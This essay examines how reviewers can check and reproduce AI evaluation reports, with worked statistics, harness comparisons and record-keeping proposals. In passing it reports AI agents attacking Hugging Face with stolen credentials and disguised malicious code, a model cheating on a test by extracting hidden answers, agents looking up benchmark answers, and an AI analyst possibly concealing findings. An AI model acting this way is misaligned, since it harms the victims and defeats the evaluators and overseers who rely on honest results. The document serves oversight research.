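The categories in the investigators' breakdown of the second tracing test add up to 101 messages, although the sample contained only 100. One message seems to fit two categories because a background script sent it after its agent's transcript had ended, so the investigators may have counted it twice. That mistake would be harmless, and they could probably explain it in a minute, but if they were unavailable, a reviewer could only guess at the cause.

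The same test shows why a reviewer should recalculate the uncertainty as well as the totals. The investigators could not find an author for one of the 100 sampled messages. By the method used above, the share of all messages that came from agents outside their set could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. The sample therefore supports the claim that their agents wrote over 95% of the messages. "Well over 95%" is their best estimate, but it is slightly stronger than the sample supports at that confidence level.

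Two figures may also differ because they measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the broader set, or about 10%, while Wijk and colleagues say it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Both figures can be right, because many agents used the message board without joining the attack.

Sometimes a reviewer has to reconstruct a figure that is missing from the records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not recover them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the correct time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:20, its third step would fall at about 14:06.

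To test this method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because the known times tended to cluster, so it mostly covered stretches where times were easy to predict.

The investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had transcript times for half of these and only estimates for the other half. The transcript times were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes. The sample was small, but it tested the method against a separate record. A reviewer could reasonably trust the order of events that were hours apart, but should be careful about events close together, especially near the start or end of a transcript.

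### When AI models do the reading

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol because they could not have done it themselves. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text that a model processes). A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them.

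The AI readers made many mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI classifier was so unreliable at separating two of the agents' projects that the investigators merged them in their charts. The tracing test gives a rough measure of omissions. The AI reader found three authors and a more thorough search found six, so the AI reader had missed at least half.

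Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

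The work was difficult partly because no AI reader could take in more than a tiny fraction of the records. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the models' explanations were often overconfident and that they had trouble getting useful work out of the models they delegated to. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked the models to set out their evidence. This was slow because the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and short transcript excerpts often made no sense without context.

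Delegated reading also limits what a reviewer will think to ask. The writer Robin Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph* that a model reading documents for someone answers only the questions she gave it, so she misses the new ones that reading them herself would have raised. The investigators, for example, added their search for falsified transcripts on the third visit, after they found the first cases while following up an earlier search.

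Software can make reading the records more manageable. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves a structured log of each run. Docent, a tool from Transluce, uses AI models to search and group large numbers of transcripts. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on several benchmarks, used this kind of AI-assisted log reading and found agents that had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Such tools are good at finding passages that deserve a closer look. Before relying on one to show that something never happened, a reviewer should measure how often it misses cases planted in similar records.

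All of these errors could be honest, but the investigators could not rule out deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more likely to do the same. They saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but Cotra said the team would have found it very hard to detect if the model had been trying to hide the most concerning material.

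A second AI reader from another developer would be a partial safeguard, because it would be less likely to share the first model's blind spots or have a reason to protect it. But the investigators could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices, so they would presumably have needed OpenAI's consent to show them to a competitor's model. People can also read a random sample without AI help. This would cover little of the material, but it would give the reviewer some passages that no model had selected or summarised.

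Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without the models. Both points seem right. A reviewer should therefore trust their findings more where people checked the underlying passages, or where two kinds of record agree, than where the only support is a model's summary.

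### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. These terms were somewhat looser than those for METR's (2025) earlier review of the methods OpenAI had used to test its open model gpt-oss-120b. For that review, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval.

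Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticized the investigation even though his chief scientist had taken part in it. He told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the limits on access. She said outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

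The investigators had anticipated some of this in a footnote. They acknowledged, as METR had in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that METR depends on good relations with companies, and said they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI for inviting them back and supplying more data. OpenAI did not pay for their time, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

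Shlegeris's objection limits what the report can be used for without casting doubt on its findings about 7 to 13 July. The footnote is harder to assess because the investigators do not say which passages their concerns affected. According to their timeline, they sent OpenAI six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August and received several rounds of feedback. Financial auditors may throw away superseded drafts, but a reviewer could learn a lot here by comparing the six versions, if they still exist.

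## When can the tests be scored or run again?

A desk review can show whether a report's claims follow from its records. A reviewer has to redo some of the work to find out whether the test gave a reliable result. She can rescore the stored outputs, rerun the same test, or try to answer the same question with a new test.

In the invented network-attack example, scoring the test again would mean reading the transcripts and deciding again which runs succeeded. Running it again would mean giving the same model the same 40 tasks in the same harness. A new test might check whether the model can break into different simulated networks built by someone else.

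| Check | What the reviewer needs | Errors it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring again | Stored outputs and the scoring rules | Miscounts, doubtful judgments, an unreliable grader | Cannot show what the model would have done in other conditions |
| Running again | The same model version, harness, settings and tasks, and a budget for computing | Lucky results, undocumented settings, invented results | Repeats any fault in the tasks |
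| New test | Access to the model, a clear statement of the original question, new tasks, a budget | Faulty or leaked tasks, conclusions that hold for only one set of tasks | A different result may have many causes |

### Scoring the stored outputs again

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model often cheated, shows how much can depend on scoring. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

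| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

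A reviewer could not work out the other two figures from the 11.3 hours alone. With the transcripts, she could calculate all three and check whether she agreed with METR about which runs were cheating. The best way to score those runs depends on what she wants to know. If a company wants to give the model honest programming work, counting cheating as failure seems right. If a regulator wants to know whether the model can get around restrictions, a successful exploit is evidence that it can.

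If the model cheated on a task, scoring the run again cannot show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Somebody would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

### When an AI model did the grading

Assessors often use an AI model to grade outputs because human grading is slow and expensive. A reviewer can run the same grader on the same outputs but may get different verdicts.

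In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how much an AI judge's results change when it is run again. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 judged which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts. The answers were the same in every run, and the judge's temperature was set to zero, which is meant to make it choose the most likely word each time. Three identical runs gave one of the models total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, for example from a win to a tie.

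The total stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the grader's preference moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. Changes were most common on prompts where the grader had shown little or no preference.

A reviewer who repeats the grading and gets nearly the same total has some reason to trust the total, but much less reason to trust any single verdict. So when a safety finding depends on a few transcripts, such as three runs in which a grader detected sabotage, people should read those transcripts.

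A grader can be consistent and still grade poorly. When Yorke asked the grader for a verdict without reasoning and gave it fewer instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and repetition alone could not show which set of verdicts was better.

Sometimes the original grader is no longer available. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three tests of how well AI models give mental health support. They could not fully reproduce one of them, MentalChat16K, because the companies that made its AI graders had withdrawn them. Newer models from the same two families gave the same responses lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores for empathy and active listening fell most, while safety scores changed less.

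A reviewer who didn't know that the AI grader had been replaced might conclude that the original assessors had inflated their scores. To check which explanation is right, she can have qualified people score a random sample of the stored responses, then compare both graders' scores with theirs. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends this kind of human check for any AI grader. NAAIMES is a group of government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

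Even if the grader is still available, a new instance cannot recall why the earlier one failed the model on a particular task, and Yorke's results suggest that it might not even reach the same verdict. If a reviewer asks it to explain the failure, its answer can be a useful second reading, like Greggory Longoni's account of another analyst's drug tests, but it is not testimony about the first reading.

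The original grader's stored output is better evidence of what happened. If that output gives reasons before the verdict, the reviewer can check them against the transcript, but they may not fully explain how the grader model reached its verdict.

### Running the same test again

To repeat a test, a reviewer needs more than the names of the model and the benchmark. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, and all the settings and prompts. The serving company matters because two companies may run the same model with different memory limits, or one may run it in a compressed form that performs worse. Outputs can also vary even at temperature zero because of how the company's computers group requests.

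Members of the network learned how much such details matter when they tested the same models together. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The initial scores were 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The American and Singaporean scores differed by 6.5 percentage points even though both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts.

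The teams found out why their results differed only after sharing their code and logs and reading the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answers differently. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%. If the Singaporean team had disbanded and left only its report, a reviewer could have seen that the original score looked low but would have struggled to explain why.

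On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the same teams' scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team got the highest score after spending extra time on its instructions and asking the model to reason step by step. Each of the three scores correctly measured how well the model did with a different amount of help.

The network published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how British, EU and Australian teams gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. On 57% of the tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 49%. A reviewer who makes one attempt per task should therefore expect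 a different list of solved tasks, even if nothing has changed.

The exercise's full report says that higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F, while the web summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, says the reverse. The full report is probably right, because it gives the same account in two analyses and says that Model F had settings that limited unlikely word choices. A reviewer who cannot ask the assessors could still settle the matter by recalculating the success rates, if the stored results were available.

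### The same model in two harnesses

The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. Someone playing an unfamiliar game would do worse if she forgot her thinking after every move and had only a few notes.

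OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

ARC Prize treats both of Astra's scores as valid because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A reviewer who reran the test with the Provider Adapter and got 99.9% would not have refuted a report of 62.7% on the Standard harness.

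Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

To repeat a test, a reviewer needs the settings as well as the right harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning turned off. If a report left out the effort setting, a reviewer could repeat everything else correctly and still get a score 45 points lower.

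### How different is too different?

Some difference between two runs is normal. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, with the same 95 tasks and settings each time. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the AI grader behaved differently from run to run, and the grader also wrote new scoring criteria each time. A reviewer who compared the best run with the worst might have suspected an error or fraud.

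Suppose a report records 12 successes in 40 attempts, or 30%, and a reviewer repeats the test and gets 20 in 40, or 50%. The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.107

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points (1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points, on either side). The model's true success rate may be the same in both tests or 40 points higher in the second, so the repeat test neither confirms nor refutes the report.

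With 200 attempts in each test and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 11 to 29 points, and the reviewer could say with some confidence that something had changed. Confirming a result takes even more attempts. If both rates were near 30%, she would need about 650 in each test to estimate the difference to within 5 points.

A reader can learn more from small tests if the report gives the result for each task. Suppose a model made one attempt at each of the same 40 tasks in two tests, and its total rose from 12 to 20. It could have solved ten new tasks and failed two it had solved before. If nothing had changed between the tests, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen only about 4% of the time. The model could also have gained 14 tasks and lost six, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the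 time. A reader who has only the totals can't tell which of these happened.

### Faults in the tasks

If a task is impossible, a model will fail it every time, and repeating the test will make the result look more reliable than it is. OpenAI found many such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that companies widely used to measure progress. In each one, a model has to fix a software fault, and hidden tests check the fix.

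OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

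The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that the model had trouble with, but the 82 faulty problems among them alone make up about 16% of the full set. OpenAI built this version of the benchmark in 2024 to remove such faults, and three experts checked every problem at the time.

OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so the models had probably seen them during training. A reviewer can't easily tell whether an old score is too high or too low, because leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them. Running the same test again would repeat both errors.

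Mathematics tests can have similar flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, published in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

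If Epoch changed only the stored answer to a problem, a reviewer could score a model's old submission against the new answer without running the model again. If Epoch changed the question, someone would have to run the model on the new version.

A new test is the best way to find out whether a conclusion depends on faults in one set of tasks, much as new rock measurements can support old ones in the nuclear field. It can also reveal whether the instructions were tuned too closely to the original tasks. If the network-attack assessor tried her four sets of instructions on the same 40 tasks for which she reported results, the last set may suit those tasks especially well. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to choose their instructions using separate tasks.

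METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was very uncertain, so METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had supplied those scores, which made them a weaker check than new tests by an independent team.

A replacement test may have faults too. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

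### What prevents repetition

The most common obstacle may be that the model is no longer available. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and companies regularly retire ordinary commercial models. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) recommends treating results from such models as "time-indexed performance snapshots" for this reason. A newer version is a poor substitute. When Sprigler and colleagues repeated another of the mental health tests with current versions of some models, a few scores changed by more than a full point. Models that anyone can download, such as the Llama model in the 2024 exercise, avoid this problem if somebody keeps a copy.

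A model may also remain available through a different interface. OpenAI now advises developers to use its newer interface, which can keep a model's reasoning between steps. A harness written for the older interface might still run without errors but lose that reasoning and produce a lower score. Rewriting the harness for the newer interface changes the test, so a reviewer who does this should run both versions on a few tasks if she can.

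Reports often leave out details needed to rebuild the original set-up. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) examined eight well-known papers that introduced tests for AI agents. None fully identified an exact copy of the software environment used for the tests, and none disclosed what the runs cost.

Cost can rule out repeating a test even when everything else is available. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra each cost about $17,000 to $50,000. Five repetitions of the run that scored 62.7% would cost about $130,000. A reviewer with less money could rerun a random selection of tasks, but small samples are often inconclusive, as in the comparison of 12 and 20 successes. She may do better to rerun the few tasks that the report's conclusion depends on most.

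Secret tasks are a harder problem because there is a good reason to keep them secret. If Epoch published all of FrontierMath, developers might train on it, as they apparently did with SWE-bench. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so one of the companies being tested can see problems that an outside reviewer cannot. The reviewer could ask Epoch to run the private problems again. That would show whether the original score was lucky, but she would still have to trust Epoch's questions and answers.

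## What should assessors leave behind?

Assessors could prevent many of these obstacles by saving the right material while they still have access to the model and remember their reasons. Accountants write their files for an experienced auditor who had no part in the work. AI assessors could likewise write for someone who knows how to test models but has never heard of their test. That reader should be able to work out what the assessors did, recalculate the score, and see which choices affected it.

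### A file that a stranger can use

For the invented network-attack test, the file would contain at least the following.

| Part of the file | What the assessor would save |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifiers for both checkpoints, and which runs used which |
| Harness and settings | A copy of the code, the original limit of 100 actions, the later limit of 200, and her reason for the change |
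| Tasks | All 60 candidates, with a reason for each of the 20 she dropped |
| Runs | Every transcript, including those of the ten discarded runs |
| Scoring rules | How many successes a task needs, and why finding the answer in a leftover file counts as failure |
| Elicitation | All four sets of instructions, with the score for each |
| Disagreements | Who objected to which conclusion, and how the team settled it |
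| Expiry | Changes that would end the finding's validity, such as further training or new tools |

Assessors should also include their less successful attempts at elicitation in the file. NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust a test while running it to record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. Suppose the model solved 3, 6, 9 and 12 tasks with the four sets of instructions. A fifth set might well have raised the score again. If the model had instead solved 7, 10, 11 and 12, the assessor was probably closer to the limit of what better instructions could achieve.

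None of the 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* survey included expiry conditions. These conditions work better as a list of changes than as a date, because a developer may alter a model next week or leave it alone for a year. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope.

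### Recording a judgement

A harness can save most of this material automatically, but only the assessor can explain her decisions. She might record one of the ten discarded runs like this:

> We excluded run 147 (task 23, attempt 2; 14 May, 16:20) and repeated it as run 203. The simulated server crashed after action 61, and its log shows that the model's own attack used up the memory. Our plan of 2 May says to repeat any run that ends in a crash, but we wrote that rule for random faults, and this crash was not random. Run 203 succeeded and is the only success on task 23. Counting run 147 as a failure instead of repeating it would lower the score from 12 of 40 tasks (30%) to 11 (27.5%). A colleague would count it as a failure, because a real attacker would have lost access to the server. The evidence is in transcripts 147 and 203 and the server log for run 147.

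A note that read "run 147 excluded (crash)" would be accurate but leave out the model's part in the crash and the effect on the score. With the longer entry, a reviewer who agrees with the colleague can correct the score. Each entry might take ten minutes to write, which is manageable for ten runs. An assessor who had discarded hundreds could write one entry for each reason and list the runs under it.

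### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for public reports on dangerous-capability tests. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and settled on 28 criteria.

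| Group | Criteria | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would suggest it is present or absent, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, how people or AI models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, methods used to get the best performance |
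| Performance | 3 | Main scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time available to consider the results, disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. To earn the half point for model version, the developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether the usual safeguards were on. To earn the whole point, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how their abilities differed from the released model's. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

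The information must appear in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule helps reviewers who read the report years later, when other documents may be hard to find.

A report must at least state whether any notable disagreements arose. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a good answer, in which three of eight team members dispute the risk rating, each for a different reason, and outside experts then back the majority by two to one. This detail helps a reviewer see which arguments to examine first.

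A developer may leave sensitive details out of the report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms in the report that it received them. That way, someone outside the company has still seen them.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly flawed test can still earn full marks. It is also inadequate as a standard for the underlying file. None of its 28 criteria covers discarded runs, and a developer could meet them all without mentioning the ten crashes or keeping any transcripts.

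### How three reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of the time, and the companies had published them in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

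Even so, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Across the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports (the total is lower than 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives). Each company could therefore improve its reports by copying what the others did better.

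None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For example, Anthropic described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

A test's format can affect whether it detects an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but it could not have discussed the one SecureBio recommended, because that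 came out later.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and grading required some judgement. For most tests, two of them graded separately before the group compared results, and they invited the companies to object. Their findings may not describe later reports. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### A shared format for results

A common file format would make records easier for outsiders to read. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers one, along with software that converts logs from Inspect and two other widely used testing frameworks. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and outputs, including an agent's use of tools. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults.

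By May 2026, the public collection held more than 200,000 results. Contributors cannot edit a record after the collection accepts it, so they must correct or retract it openly. Conflicting results stay side by side. For example, evaluators reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because they used different test harnesses.

The format allows incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. A valid record may contain little more than a model's name and a score. Even a complete record consists mainly of settings and results, so the assessor would still need her own notes to explain what she did with run 147.

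### Redaction statements

A developer may remove material from a report before publication, and readers usually can't tell how much it mattered. METR addresses this at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The report on the Hugging Face attack has a similar statement about OpenAI's redactions, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

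Such a statement is useful because it comes from people who have seen the missing material, but it still depends on their view of what is important. A detail that made no difference to METR's conclusions might matter to an insurer asking a different question.

METR (2026) gave readers more information in its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so a reviewer can see which conclusions she cannot fully check. METR published two versions of the review, each with an appendix explaining how it did the work and how the versions differed.

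METR shared some of this information about its GPT-5 evaluation only in online comments. Lucas Sato of METR told readers that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also confirmed that the tested model was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that it would be good to specify this. If he had left before anyone asked, a later reviewer might not have learned what was missing.

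A report without a redaction statement is harder to interpret. The developer may have removed nothing, the assessors may not have thought to include one, or their terms of access may prevent them from independently disclosing redactions, as in the summer pilot at OpenAI.

The assessor's usual practice helps a reader decide between these explanations. Suppose developers remove something important from 20 of every 100 reports. If an assessor never writes redaction statements, the probability that something important was removed from a given report stays at 20%. Now suppose she writes one whenever she honestly can, but forgets in a tenth of those cases. Of 100 reports, 20 would lack a statement because something important was removed, and 8 because she forgot. The probability that something important was removed from a report without a statement is then 20/28, or about 71%.

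### Hashes and signed logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An assessor could use one as follows:

1. When testing ends, she puts the transcripts, settings and notes into one archive and calculates its hash.
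2. She sends the hash to an outside organisation, which records the date, or prints it in the public report.
3. Years later, a reviewer gets the archive from whoever has kept it and calculates the hash again.
4. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the archive since the assessor calculated the first one.

Recording a hash of the transcripts takes almost no effort, and the developer has little reason to object because nobody can read the transcripts from the hash. Keeping a copy of the hash outside the archive is essential, because otherwise someone who could alter the archive could also replace the hash.

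A matching hash doesn't show that the records were true or complete to begin with. Cetero Research could have hashed its false laboratory records, and the hashes would still match today.

A signed log makes it harder to change records during testing. The harness writes each event to the log as it happens, adds the hash of the previous entry, and signs the new entry with a secret key. If someone later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. If the harness also logs the start of every run, an assessor cannot quietly drop the runs she dislikes. Someone with the key could still rebuild the whole log, so the harness should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider.

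The Hugging Face investigators could not rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it. Hourly hashes of the board, stored on a computer the agents couldn't reach, would have let the investigators check whether older messages had changed.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Even a signed log does not prove that a score came from a particular model. For this, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running tests in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read or interfere with what happens inside. Their method works like this:

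1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor check that statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates hashes of the model, code and questions.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links these hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
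5. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, she can check that its hash matches the tested one.

The final step would reveal whether the checkpoint had changed, because different checkpoints have different hashes. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and gave a small Llama 3.1 model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
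|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure they give for the extra cost, 21.7 times, compares the GPU with an ordinary processor. At these rates, a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were longer than a million tokens. Enclaves that include a GPU might reduce the extra cost to about five times, but in 2025 they could not spread a large model across several GPUs.

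If the hardware is secure, the signed statement shows that a given program tested a given model and produced a given score. Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. The statement cannot show that the test was good. In the network-attack test, the enclave would have certified the script's score of 37.5%, which counted the three tasks the model solved with the leftover file as successes. The prototype is designed to release only an overall result, so a later reviewer could not find that mistake unless the auditor had arranged to save the transcripts.

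### Deposit and handover

If an assessor leaves the only copy of her file with the developer, she relies on the company she was assessing to preserve it. She could deposit a copy with a third party, such as a government institute. Storing the copy would cost little. At about four characters per token, 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each would take up roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

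Security is a bigger problem because a second copy gives attackers another place to steal from. For example, METR and Redwood's full report on OpenAI's monitoring would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators have not agreed on how much to share. UK AISI listed this as an open question after a discussion in early 2026, because openness about methods can help others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

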